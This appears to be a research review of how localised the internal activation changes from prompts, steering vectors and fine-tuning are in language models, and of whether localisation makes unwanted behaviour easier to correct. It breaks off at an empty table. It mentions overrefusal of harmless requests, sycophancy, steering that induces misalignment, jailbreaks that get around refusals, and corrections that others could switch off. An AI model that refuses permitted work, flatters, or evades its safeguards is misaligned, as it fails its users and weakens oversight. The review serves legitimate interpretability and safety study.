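# How localised are the changes that prompts and fine-tuning make inside language models, and does localisation make them easier to correct?

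## Representations, shifts and correction: the basic ideas

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how an input becomes a prediction. Developers then adapt the trained model by writing instructions into its input, adding vectors to its internal state while it runs, or training it further on a smaller set of examples, which is called fine-tuning. Each method changes the numbers that the model computes as it produces an answer.

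Researchers can compare those numbers before and after an adaptation to see whether the difference sits in a small part of the network or is spread throughout it. This matters for correction because adaptation sometimes introduces unwanted behaviour, such as bad medical advice or refusals of harmless questions, and a compact cause looks easier to remove than a diffuse one. Whether it is easier depends partly on how one defines "compact" and "removal".

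### Inside a model, on one short prompt

A capable language model completes the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to teach newcomers how such models work. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four). It turns each token into a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

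Each layer adds to these vectors instead of replacing them. If x is the vector at one position as it enters a layer, the vector that leaves is x + a + f, where a is the output of the layer's attention block and f is the output of its feed-forward block (ignoring normalisation steps). This running total is called the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, that an activation at any depth is therefore a sum of contributions from everything earlier, so a researcher can work out how much each part of the network added.

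An attention block consists of many parallel attention heads. At the position of "in", a head computes an attention weight for that position and every earlier one, forms a weighted sum of transformed activations from those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at "in". One pair of the head's weight matrices determines which positions it reads from, and another pair determines what information it moves. Information about "Eiffel" and "Tower" reaches the position where the model must produce "Paris" only through attention heads.

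A feed-forward block handles each position separately. It uses one matrix to expand the vector into a larger set of numbers (the neurons), applies a nonlinear function, and uses a second matrix to return the result to the original width. These blocks hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. In a common account of factual recall, feed-forward blocks at the tokens of the name supply what the model has stored about the tower, and heads in later layers carry the location to the last position. A final step converts the activation at that position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Heads, feed-forward blocks and whole layers all count as components.

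A direction is a unit vector v in the space of activations. The dot product of v with an activation h gives the amount of h that lies along v. Many researchers assume that concepts correspond to directions, so that one might stand for "French" and another for "refuse this request". Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, defend a weak form of this assumption. They argue that approximate linearity is common enough to make interventions work, though it may not hold for every concept, layer or model. Networks also appear to represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, which is known as superposition. Pushing an activation along one direction therefore tends to disturb other features a little.

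### Prompts, steering vectors and fine-tuning

Ostermann and colleagues classify adaptation methods by what they modify. A prompt modifies only the input. Adding "Answer in German" before the sentence about the tower leaves the weights unchanged, but it gives the attention heads at every later position extra positions to draw on, so the activations differ through all the layers. The difference lasts only as long as the instruction is in the input.

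Steering changes the activations directly. It replaces h at a chosen layer with h + αv, where v is a steering vector (not necessarily of length one) and the number α sets the strength. A common way to compute v is to run the model on examples that show some behaviour and on examples that show its opposite, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. Like a prompt, a steering vector has an effect only while it is applied.

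Full fine-tuning changes the model's weights, potentially all of them, and the change stays until further training overwrites it or someone restores the old weights. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a variant called low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weight matrix W and learns an addition to it, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes of 4096 × 4096 for W and 8 for the rank, which is the width of B and the height of A. At those sizes, full fine-tuning would train about 16.8 million numbers per matrix, while LoRA would train 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, roughly 0.4 per cent as many.

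A rank-8 LoRA update to a single matrix can change that matrix's output within only eight dimensions. But LoRA usually updates many layers, and the nonlinear steps between them mix the results, so the combined effect on the residual stream can spread over far more than eight dimensions. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, yet it may still move activations mostly in one direction. So researchers have to measure how compact the change in activations is, since they can't infer it from the training method.

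### The shift, and the tools for studying it

The shift measures how a prompt, steering vector or fine-tuning changes the activations that a model computes on the same text. It is δ(x) = h′(x) − h(x), where h′(x) and h(x) are the activations with and without the intervention, at the same layer and the same token of the text x. If the intervention is a prompt, the comparison covers only the tokens that both inputs share. The total shift size is the squared length of δ, averaged over many texts, and concentration is the share of that total that lies along one direction or a few.

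Steering adds the same vector, αv, on every input, so the shift is perfectly concentrated at the layer where the vector is added. It may no longer be so a few layers later, because the added vector affects the outputs of heads and feed-forward blocks differently on different texts. Any claim about how concentrated a shift is should therefore specify the layer.

Directional ablation removes the component of an activation h along a unit vector v by replacing h with h − (h·v)v, leaving everything perpendicular to v unchanged. This does not necessarily undo a shift caused by fine-tuning. If the component was 2 in the original model and fine-tuning raised it to 5, ablation sets it to 0, whereas undoing the shift would return it to 2. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that the ablated activation is not guaranteed to be meaningful, and that some models produce nonsense after ablation.

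*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes activation patching as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from another. For example, a researcher can run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence, save the activation at one layer and position, and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation contained enough information to change the answer. If the answer stays "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. The saved activations can also come from a different model, such as the version before fine-tuning.

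To address superposition, researchers train sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild an activation from a longer list of numbers, commonly 16 to 128 times longer, of which only a few can be nonzero at once. Each entry in the list has its own direction, and researchers hope that each corresponds to one intelligible feature. The rebuilt activation is only approximate, so the analysis leaves out anything the autoencoder misses.

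A crosscoder extends the idea to several models by learning one list of features for all of them and giving each model its own set of directions for rebuilding its activations (*Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, 2026). Comparing the lengths of a feature's directions shows which model uses it. On the scale in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a value near 0.5 marks a feature that the original and the fine-tuned model share, and a value near 1 marks one that only the original has. One common way of enforcing sparsity during training can distort this comparison by making shared features look as if they belonged to a single model.

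### Three senses of "localised"

Calling a change localised can mean that the shift lies along few directions, that few components produce it (say, a dozen attention heads or a single layer), or that it affects few inputs. In the last case, the model behaves differently on questions about one topic and as before on everything else. Research on editing facts uses "locality" in this last sense. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a check on whether changing one fact alters unrelated knowledge, so an edit can pass it wherever in the network the altered weights are.

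A shift can be localised in one sense but not in others. In an invented example, a telephone company fine-tunes an assistant, which afterwards recommends the company's most expensive plan. Engineers find forty components, scattered over thirty layers, that each add a vector of length 0.1 along the same direction v. After the last component, the shift has length 4 and lies wholly along v, so it is fully localised in terms of directions. It is diffuse in terms of components, because switching off any one of them removes only a fortieth of the shift. If the same shift also appears when the assistant processes recipes and poems, where it has no visible effect, it is not localised in terms of inputs either.

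A change can also be confined to one component but spread across many directions. Suppose fine-tuning alters only one attention head, which now copies the name of the product the user last mentioned into the answer. The vector the head adds for a kettle differs from the one it adds for a mortgage, so over many conversations the shift spreads across as many directions as the head's width allows.

Even within one sense of "localised", the verdict can depend on the threshold. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) uses an unusually explicit rule for layers. It intervenes on one third of the layers at a time and calls the effect localised if one third recovers at least half of the full gain and each of the others recovers less than a quarter. In a model with seven billion parameters, the first third recovered 43.7 points of the full 89.3-point gain, and the other two recovered 4.3 and 0.5. The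 first third fell just short of half, so the rule classed the effect as distributed, though many readers would place it in the early layers. The three thirds add up to only 48.5 points, which means that much of the gain appears only when the intervention covers several thirds at once. According to the paper, its labels describe where an intervention works, and identifying where the failure comes from would require further evidence.

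### What counts as a correction

Correctability is how fully one can remove an unwanted behaviour, at what cost to other abilities, and how lastingly. Four tests make this concrete.

A correction has to remove the unwanted behaviour. Almost every study tests this, and Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call it efficacy. Their example is overrefusal, where a model declines a harmless request, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The correction passes if the model now answers.

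A correction must also preserve the model's other abilities, a requirement that Goyal and Daumé usefully divide in two. First, the corrected model should still write fluently and do mathematics, which standard benchmarks can check. Second, it should keep the behaviours closest to the one removed. In their example, it should still refuse to help people who want to build a bomb. Damage to these closely related behaviours is easy to miss because it may not lower the model's score on a general benchmark.

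A correction has to hold on new inputs. A model may stop giving an unwanted answer to the prompts its developers used, then give it again when someone rephrases the question. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) test for this by editing facts in a model and then switching from sentence completion to multiple-choice questions. Neighbouring behaviours also need testing on new inputs, because a model that still refuses plainly harmful requests may comply when someone uses a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals.

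Finally, the correction has to survive further training. Developers routinely fine-tune models again for unrelated reasons, and *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that this can remove earlier edits. A harder test deliberately tries to bring the behaviour back. Guo and colleagues retrain an edited model on half of the facts they had removed and check whether the other half returns. Ostermann and colleagues count it as a merit that prompts and steering vectors are easy to reverse, but this also means that someone other than the developer may be able to switch the correction off.

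### Why localisation might help, and why it might not

We might expect localisation to make faults easier to correct, because a repair that changes less of the model should do less damage and take less work to find and apply. If a fault lies along one direction out of 4096, ablating that direction leaves the other 4095 unchanged. If a few heads produce it, one can restore those heads to their state before fine-tuning and keep whatever else fine-tuning taught. If it arises only on certain inputs, a filter can apply the correction only to those inputs. Each sense of "localised" calls for a different repair, so evidence that a fault has few directions does not justify replacing heads.

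This reasoning can fail in at least two ways. The direction may serve other purposes, as we would expect from superposition, and removing it would then remove useful behaviour too. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a later layer can cancel a large activation, so the direction that holds most of the shift may not be the one that drives the behaviour.

Redundancy also makes correction harder. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied models that write a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation, and in five models they traced the sign mostly to the last quarter of the layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting a single direction flipped 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in held-out calculus problems. In Phi-4, the decision occurred at the same relative depth, but the same intervention flipped almost no signs because about fifteen layers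 each wrote the sign again. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) reports a similar result for steering in general: the location of information was a poor predictor of how a model would respond, whereas a small trial dose of the intervention predicted it well. These results suggest that locating a fault can justify trying a repair but does not reliably show whether the repair will work.

Whether localisation helps also depends on which components the method identifies. Guo and colleagues found that restricting an edit to the components with the largest effect on the output often worked no better than updating the whole model, while restricting it to the layers that look up the fact made the edit harder to reverse. They argue that methods based on the output tend to identify the components that extract and format a fact, so editing those components leaves the fact itself in the model, where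 it can still be reached by another route.

A compact correction may even do worse on the fourth test. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) finds that edited facts fade under later training more readily than facts from the original training, and suggests that this is because an edit is confined to one layer while ordinary knowledge is spread over several. The paper does not test this hypothesis directly. If it is right, a small repair would be easier to make but less likely to survive later training.

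## Measuring how concentrated a shift is

Nearly every measure of concentration starts from the same kind of matrix. A researcher records the shift at one layer and one token position for each of N texts, and each shift becomes a row. With 1,000 texts and activations of 4,096 dimensions, the matrix has 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns. The measures compute different things from this matrix, so the same matrix can look concentrated on one measure and diffuse on another.

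### From a matrix of shifts to a share

If δᵢ is the shift on text i, the total shift size is

S = (‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_N‖²) / N.

Activations are much longer in some layers and models than in others, so comparing them requires dividing S by the average squared length of the original activations. Some studies instead report the cosine between the activations before and after, which can make a large shift look small. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, separately on four tasks. The average cosines were at least 0.96 at all three layers examined, but two vectors of equal length with that cosine still differ by a vector 28 per cent as long as either. When Chopra passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder, the cosine between the lists of features fell as low as 0.56.

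Part of the shift may be the same on every text. If μ is the average of the rows, then

S = ‖μ‖² + the average of ‖δᵢ − μ‖²,

and ‖μ‖²/S is the share due to the mean shift. It equals 1 for a steering vector at the layer where it is added, and 0 if the shifts on different texts cancel out. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, use this share as the first step in a series of increasingly flexible maps from one prompt's activations to another's. They compute the mean on some inputs and check how much of the shift it accounts for on others. This precaution matters because the average of a few random vectors is never quite zero.

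Researchers often have a particular direction in mind, such as a steering vector for flattery. The share of the shift along a unit vector v is the average of (δᵢ·v)², divided by S. For a single shift, this is the squared cosine of the angle between the shift and v.

If no direction has been chosen in advance, a singular value decomposition of the matrix of shifts can find them. The first direction it finds holds the most of the total, the second holds the most of what remains among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the average squared lengths of the shifts along these directions (the eigenvalues of the matrix of shifts multiplied by its own transpose and divided by N). They add up to S, so the share of the top k directions is (λ₁ + … + λₖ)/S.

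The participation ratio condenses the whole list into one number:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that the participation ratio works as a soft count of directions. If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is exactly n, and one more tiny eigenvalue barely changes it. If the eigenvalues are 80, 10, 5 and 5, the ratio is 100²/(6,400 + 100 + 25 + 25) = 10,000/6,550, or about 1.5, although the shift has four directions.

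The ratio's insensitivity to small eigenvalues can also mislead. If the first eigenvalue stays at 80 and the remaining 20 is spread evenly over the other 4,095 directions, the ratio is still only 1.56. Capturing 99 per cent of the shift takes four directions in the earlier example but nearly 3,900 in this one, so undoing the whole shift is a very different problem in each.

Many studies, including Chopra's, subtract the mean shift from every row before decomposing the matrix. The eigenvalues then measure only how the shift varies between inputs, not what is common to all of them. If the mean holds 90 per cent of the total and the rest is spread thinly across many directions, the top direction holds at least 90 per cent before centring and perhaps 5 per cent after it. Centring removes a steering vector's shift entirely, because that shift is the same for every input. A figure for "variance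 explained" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the mean was subtracted first.

### A worked example in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose that fine-tuning shifts an activation by a vector of length 10, with a component of 3 along a unit vector v that stands for flattery. The share of the squared length along v is 3²/10², or 9 per cent. If the activation has 4,096 dimensions, the shares along 4,096 perpendicular directions add up to 100 per cent, so a direction chosen at random would have a share of 1/4,096 on average, or about 0.024 per cent. The share along the flattery direction is about 370 times as large.

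A second fine-tune shifts the same activation by a vector of length 40, with a component of 6 along v. That component is twice as large as in the first model, but its share of the squared length is only 36/1,600, or 2.25 per cent, about 92 times the random figure. If flattery depends on the distance moved along v, the second model will flatter more, even though its shift is less concentrated. It has also changed more in other respects, since the part of its shift perpendicular to v has length 39.5, against 9.5 in the first model. Removing v might stop the flattery in both models, but it would leave the second much further from the original.

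The share and the distance need to appear together, because ranking these two models by share alone would put them in the wrong order for flattery, and the distance doesn't show how much else changed.

### What distorts the figures

Averaging before measuring can make a diffuse shift look concentrated. For example, the first fine-tune might move the activation on each of 1,000 texts by 3 along v and by about 9.5 in another direction that varies randomly from text to text. On each text, the share along v is 9 per cent. Averaging the shifts first mostly cancels the varying parts, reducing their squared length from 91 to about 0.09. The 9 along v remains, so the averaged shift lies 99 per cent along v. Both figures are correct, but only the 9 per cent describes the shift on a typical text.

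Because the measures use squared lengths, a few extreme inputs can dominate them. If 99 texts have shifts of length 1 and one text has a shift of length 30, that one text supplies 90 per cent of the total squared length, and its direction will look like the main direction of the whole fine-tune. Repeating the calculation with every shift scaled to length 1 is a quick check for this. The choice of texts also matters, because fine-tuning may have a larger effect on texts about its own subject than on others. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives separate figures for prompts related to the fine-tuning and for neutral ones.

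The baseline of 1/4,096 is appropriate if activations vary equally in all directions, but natural activations vary much more along some directions than others. Suppose 5 per cent of the ordinary variation between texts lies along v. The difference in activations between two unrelated texts would then have about 5 per cent of its squared length along v, and the 9 per cent in the worked example would be 1.8 times the baseline instead of 370 times. Comparing the shift with one from a harmless fine-tune of the same model, using the same method and amount of data, also shows how much of the share along v comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

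A direction found by searching needs an even larger share to be distinguishable from chance. If someone compares a shift with 65,536 autoencoder features in 4,096 dimensions and picks the best match, chance alone would produce a share of roughly 0.5 per cent, about twenty times the average for a single random direction. It is safest to choose v using one set of texts and measure its share on another.

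Concentration can also vary widely between layers. Chopra flagged directions that disturbed unusually many autoencoder features. At layer 7, the largest of these held 68 to 89 per cent of the centred shift, depending on the task. At layer 22 of 26, the largest held 17 to 33 per cent. The same fine-tunes could therefore be described as nearly one-dimensional at one layer and fairly diffuse at another. These figures come from one model with a billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold in larger ones.

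Token position raises a similar problem. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and compared successive stages of post-training in two model families. From about the middle layers on, swapping activations between stages transferred the change in answers when done at the positions after the text, which contain the question and the answer cue, but not when done at the tokens of the text itself. Measuring shifts only at the text's tokens would therefore have missed the ones that carried the change.

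Small samples make shifts look more concentrated than they are. Twenty texts give a matrix with at most twenty directions, so the top five must hold at least a quarter of the total whatever the model is like. For the centred participation ratio, Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule,

1/measured ≈ 1/N + 1/Q + 1/true,

where N is the number of inputs and Q the number of neurons sampled. The rule assumes that all three quantities are large and that the inputs have activations of similar length. Researchers can record every dimension of a language model's activations, so the second term drops out. With a true ratio of 200 and only 100 texts, the measured ratio would be about 67. Chun and colleagues largely remove the bias by averaging only over products of different inputs, so that no input is multiplied by itself.

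Noise has the opposite effect, making a shift look less concentrated. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that when each row is an average over several contexts, estimation error adds a little to every eigenvalue. If noise adds just 0.01 to each of the 4,096 eigenvalues in the earlier example, the total rises from 100 to 141 and the participation ratio doubles from 1.5 to 3.0. The paper's remedy is to split the contexts into two halves and use only what the halves have in common, since independent errors will differ between them.

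### Why shifts tend to be largest near the output

A shift can also be concentrated in certain layers. Researchers have long observed that fine-tuning changes later layers more than earlier ones, so practitioners often freeze the early layers or apply LoRA updates only to the late ones. The later layers may change more simply because training computes its corrections backwards from the output, which could give the layers nearest the output larger updates. Billa (2026) tested this explanation in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, using 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

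Billa compared activations on 290 short inputs at seven depths, averaging over the tokens of each input. To calculate the main measure, Procrustes distance, Billa centred the matrices of activations from before and after fine-tuning, scaled them to the same size, and rotated one to fit the other as closely as possible. The remaining distance lies between 0 and 1.41. A line fitted through the seven distances has a positive slope if the change grows towards the output. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary training runs and close to zero in the other. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, another 2026 comparison, found much the same pattern in a single fine-tuned model, where the early layers stayed similar and the last three diverged.

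To test whether larger updates near the output fully explain the slope, Billa rescaled each layer's update after every training step to one thousandth of the size of that layer's weights. This keeps the direction of each update but removes the differences in relative size, so the slope should vanish if the explanation is complete. The table gives the slopes for models trained further on next-word prediction. In a sequential model, the feed-forward block reads the output of the attention block, while in a parallel model both blocks read the same input.

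| Model | Blocks | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equalised updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| OPT-1.3B | sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

Update size explains the slope entirely in the smallest Pythia model and not at all in OPT-125m or GPT-2. Among the small models, the type of block seems to matter, but at just over a billion parameters the order reverses and the parallel model has the steeper slope. The training objective matters too. Billa used two methods to train the four small models in the table to give matching vectors to two versions of the same sentence. With equalised updates, the slope stayed positive in only two of these eight cases. Billa concludes that the depth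 pattern has several causes, which vary with the model's architecture, training objective and size.

That conclusion seems right, but the control disrupted Pythia-160m far more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Billa chose the size of the equalised updates to produce about as much overall change as ordinary training, yet the distance two-fifths of the way up this network was 0.96 with equalised updates and 0.09 without them. The slope was zero despite this large peak in the middle layers. The comparison at larger scale uses only two models, and none of the runs used instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, the kinds of training that matter most for assistants.

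Even with equalised updates, a positive slope doesn't show that later layers have a special role. The residual stream accumulates, so the activations near the output contain the effects of every changed layer before them. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that the relative size of the shift between two prompts also grew with depth, from less than a hundredth in the early layers to between a tenth and one at the top. Larger updates near the output can't explain this growth, because changing a prompt doesn't update any weights.

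Billa's distance also leaves out some changes that matter for correction. Centring removes any shift shared by all activations, so the distance would be zero if fine-tuning only added the same vector to each one. How concentrated a change appears depends heavily on the measure. With centred kernel alignment, an index of whether the same inputs remain similar to one another, Billa finds that the last of the seven depths accounts for 98 to 100 per cent of the change in GPT-2 and OPT-125m. For OPT-125m trained on next-word prediction, Billa's Procrustes distances give a share of only 56 per cent.

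The layers that change most are not reliably the best places to intervene. In a small follow-up, Billa placed LoRA updates either in the layers that had changed most or in randomly chosen ones, with the same number of trainable parameters. The targeted placement did better in five of six comparisons in Mamba, a model that processes text without attention, but in BERT-base the random placement reached a lower loss on two of three objectives. Spreading the updates thinly over all layers did better than both in most cases.

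### The largest part of a shift and the part that drives behaviour

A direction's share of a shift's squared length can also differ from its share of the effect, because the later layers of a model respond strongly to movement along some directions and hardly at all to movement along others. Suppose a shift is 9a + 3b, where a and b are perpendicular unit vectors. Direction a accounts for 90 per cent of the squared length. But if the model's score for a flattering answer rises by 0.1 for each unit along a and by 2 for each unit along b, then a adds 0.9 to the score and b adds 6, which is 87 per cent of the total effect.

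More generally, if g is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation, a direction v contributes roughly (g·v)(δ·v) to the change in the score. The share of the shift along v depends only on the second factor, so a direction can account for much of the shift but have little effect on the score. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, found such a mismatch when they steered a model with shifts taken from a harmful fine-tune. The direction along which the shifts varied most produced no harmful answers by itself, while the mean shift produced many. However, they rescaled the vectors, so they did not compare the parts at their natural sizes.

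To find out whether v drives a behaviour, a researcher has to intervene on it. Let h be the original activation and h′ = h + δ the activation after fine-tuning. The researcher first runs the original model and replaces h with h + (δ·v)v, which adds only the part of the shift along v. If the behaviour appears, that part is sufficient. The researcher then runs the fine-tuned model and replaces h′ with h′ − (δ·v)v, which removes only that part. If the behaviour disappears, that part is necessary. Unlike directional ablation, the second step requires running both models on the same text. For a narrowly fine-tuned model, the direction of the mean shift is the natural first candidate for v.

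The two steps can give different results. If adding the component produces the behaviour but removing it doesn't stop the behaviour, the fine-tuned model probably has another way to produce it. If removing the component stops the behaviour but adding it has no effect, v produces the behaviour only in combination with other parts of the shift.

Both steps need a control that adds or removes a vector of the same length along another direction, preferably one along which natural activations vary about as much. They also need a check that the model still writes sensible text, since flattery would also disappear if the model produced nonsense. A negative result at one layer doesn't show that v is irrelevant, because later layers may write the same component again, as Phi-4's did with its wrong minus signs. If they do, the researcher has to remove the component at those layers too before ruling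 v out.

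## Changing an instruction, and replacing it with a steering vector

Changing an instruction is the simplest case to study, because the weights stay the same and deleting the instruction removes its effect. Researchers can record a model's activations on the same texts under two instructions and look for a rule that turns the first set of activations into the second. They can then apply the rule while the model runs under the first instruction and test whether the model behaves as if it had received the second. If the best rule is to add the same vector every time, the effect of changing the instruction lies along a single direction.

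Cheng and Kriegeskorte did this with three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also take images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). They used six datasets, each built around two attributes. One contains 1,920 short stories, 30 for each combination of eight topics and eight emotions, so each story can be paired with either "What topic is this text about?" or "What emotion does this text express?". The researchers recorded every layer's activation at the last input token, just before the model starts its answer.

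Some pairs of prompts asked about two different attributes, and some asked about the same attribute twice. Others started from an irrelevant question, such as "What is the capital of France?". Switching from an irrelevant question to a relevant one produced the largest shifts, and switching between two yes-or-no questions about the same attribute produced the smallest.

### Five maps from one prompt to another

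For each pair of prompts, Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted five maps from the first prompt's activations to the second's. Each map is meant to include the one before it as a special case.

| Map | What it does to every activation |
|---|---|
| Translation | Adds the same vector |
| Rigid, uniform scaling | Also rotates or reflects the whole set of activations, and enlarges or shrinks it evenly |
| Rigid, axis scaling | Also rescales each coordinate by its own factor |
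| Affine | Multiplies by any matrix, then adds a vector |
| Nonlinear | Applies a small neural network |

They fitted each map on four fifths of the texts and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every text had been used for testing. The score, R², is the fraction of the shift's average squared length that the map removes. If that average is 100 and the mapped activations are still an average squared distance of 30 from their targets, R² is 0.7. The incremental R² is the gain over the previous map in the list. For translation, R² is the share due to the mean shift.

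An invented example shows why R² can be high even when a map misses what matters. Suppose four stories cover every combination of topic (work or family) and emotion (joy or anger). Under the topic question, a story's first coordinate is 3 for work or −3 for family, and its second is 1 for joy or −1 for anger. Two stories on the same topic are then 2 apart, and two with the same emotion are 6 apart. Under the emotion question, the first coordinate is 1 or −1 and the second is 3 or −3, so stories with the same emotion are 2 apart and stories on the same topic are 6 apart. Switching from the topic question to the emotion question also moves every story by 10 along a third coordinate.

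Each story's shift has a squared length of 2² + 2² + 10² = 108, and the common movement accounts for 100 of it, so translation has an R² of 93 per cent. But translation moves all four stories together, which leaves the distances between them unchanged and the stories still grouped by topic. Uniform scaling adds 1.5 points. Scaling each coordinate separately adds the last 6 and produces all of the regrouping.

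The real results partly follow this pattern. Translation explained the largest share of the shift in all six groups of prompt pairs and dominated in the early layers. The affine map made the next largest contribution, followed by rotation with uniform scaling, while axis scaling and the nonlinear map each added little. These extra contributions came mainly in the middle and late layers. The paper charts the shares but doesn't give exact values.

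To measure regrouping, Cheng and Kriegeskorte checked whether the distances between activations matched the categories the second prompt asks about. Translation and uniform scaling cannot improve this measure, because they leave the order of the distances unchanged. Axis scaling helped somewhat, but only the affine and nonlinear maps came close to the arrangement the second prompt produces, with the nonlinear map slightly closer.

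They take the affine map's success as a sign that prompts mix features across dimensions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the axis-scaling map can stretch activations only along the coordinates in which the model stores them. In the invented example, topic and emotion each have their own coordinate. In a real model, the direction for emotion probably combines thousands of coordinates, so stretching activations along it would require the affine map even if nothing else changed. The part of the shift that translation doesn't capture might therefore involve two directions or two thousand, and the incremental R² cannot distinguish these cases.

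The small gain from the nonlinear map is also hard to interpret. The network has 512 hidden units, so its outputs can vary along at most 512 directions, while the affine map's outputs can vary along more. Cheng and Kriegeskorte rightly treat the network's contribution as a lower bound on what a nonlinear map could explain.

They do report a count of directions, which they call alignment dimensionality. They take the matrix of covariances between the coordinates under one prompt and those under the other, and count the singular values that exceed 1 per cent of the largest. Llama-3-8B tended to have the lowest counts of the three language models. The stories had higher counts than the other two text datasets in all three models, even where the more flexible maps explained little extra. The count measures how many directions the two sets of activations share, not how many the shift occupies.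 If two prompts produced identical activations, the shift would be zero but the count could still be large.

The vector that translation adds also depends partly on the texts used to find it. In Llama-3-8B, maps fitted to a reworded emotion question worked almost as well for the original wording, except in the earliest layers. But when Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted the maps on the stories and applied them to a dataset of writing styles, translation explained much less in the deeper layers. Maps fitted on the writing styles transferred better to the stories. A steering vector taken from one collection of texts may therefore represent both the instruction and something about that collection.

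### Swapping one activation

A map can fit the activations well without reproducing the behaviour, so Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tested the maps by activation patching. They ran the model under prompt A, replaced the last input token's activation at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model generate up to 50 tokens. They then used a keyword check to see whether the answer addressed prompt B's question and whether it was correct.

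For comparison, Cheng and Kriegeskorte inserted the activation that the model computes under prompt B on the same input. This swap does not reproduce a full run under prompt B, because the earlier positions still hold prompt A and attention heads in the later layers read from them as the model generates text. They describe the result as an upper bound on what a fitted map can recover. The bound applies only to imitating the effect of prompt B, since a vector longer than the natural shift might push the behaviour further.

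Averaged over models and datasets, translation alone (adding a single vector) changed the answers substantially, and each more flexible map brought them closer to the comparison. In a few printed examples from LLaVA-OneVision, prompt A asked whether there were people in a picture and prompt B asked how many. For five pictures with people, adding the vector at layer 22 turned "yes" into a number, and four of the five numbers matched the comparison. For two pictures without people, the answer stayed "no" instead of becoming zero.

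When prompt A was the question about the capital of France, the same procedure turned "Paris" into "two" for almost every picture, however many people were in it. Rotation with uniform scaling matched the comparison in five of seven cases. This suggests that the last activation already contained some information about the number of people, but in directions that later layers did not use for the answer. A single added vector could make the model answer with a number, but could not move the information about each picture into the directions that those layers used.

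Translation did worse in Qwen3-VL. In all five printed examples, the model still answered that yes, there were people, whereas with the affine map it gave a count every time. These examples are illustrations and don't give reliable success rates, but they do show that one vector can be enough to change the instruction in one model and fail to make the same change in another.

### Imitating a prompt at every token

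An instruction changes the activations at each token of the answer, not only at the last input token. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured these changes and tried to replace them with simpler ones. They let a model write an answer with an instruction in the input, such as one to flatter the user, and then ran the model on the same answer without the instruction. They call the difference in activations at a given token and layer the accumulated effect of the prompt, because it includes the contributions of all layers up to that point.

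They also measured each layer's local effect. They fed the layer the previous layer's activations from a run with the instruction, but replaced those at the instruction's own tokens with activations from an ordinary run. The resulting change in output shows how much the layer adds by taking information directly from the instruction's tokens. Some layers added almost nothing after the first few tokens of the question, and these alternated with layers that added more.

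The accumulated effect also varied greatly from token to token. For flattery, it was strongest at the ends of sentences and at points where the answer could turn towards or away from agreement with the user. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so it does not copy this pattern. Heyman and Vandeputte instead replaced each activation h with

h + α λ(h) z, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b).

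Here z is a fixed direction, α sets the overall strength, and w and b are learned numbers that determine how much of z to add based on the activation. Heyman and Vandeputte call this a rank-1 intervention because the added vector varies in length but always lies along z. They applied it either at one layer or at all layers, with a separate direction for each layer.

They trained these replacements on answers in which the instruction had worked, and tested them on three traits: evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user regardless of merit) and a tendency to make things up. Language models scored the answers for the trait and for coherence. The table gives the average trait score out of 100, with each method's strength adjusted so that its answers were as coherent as those from the prompt. The first steering method uses a vector found by subtracting average activations, and the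 other four were trained to reproduce the activations that the prompt produces.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
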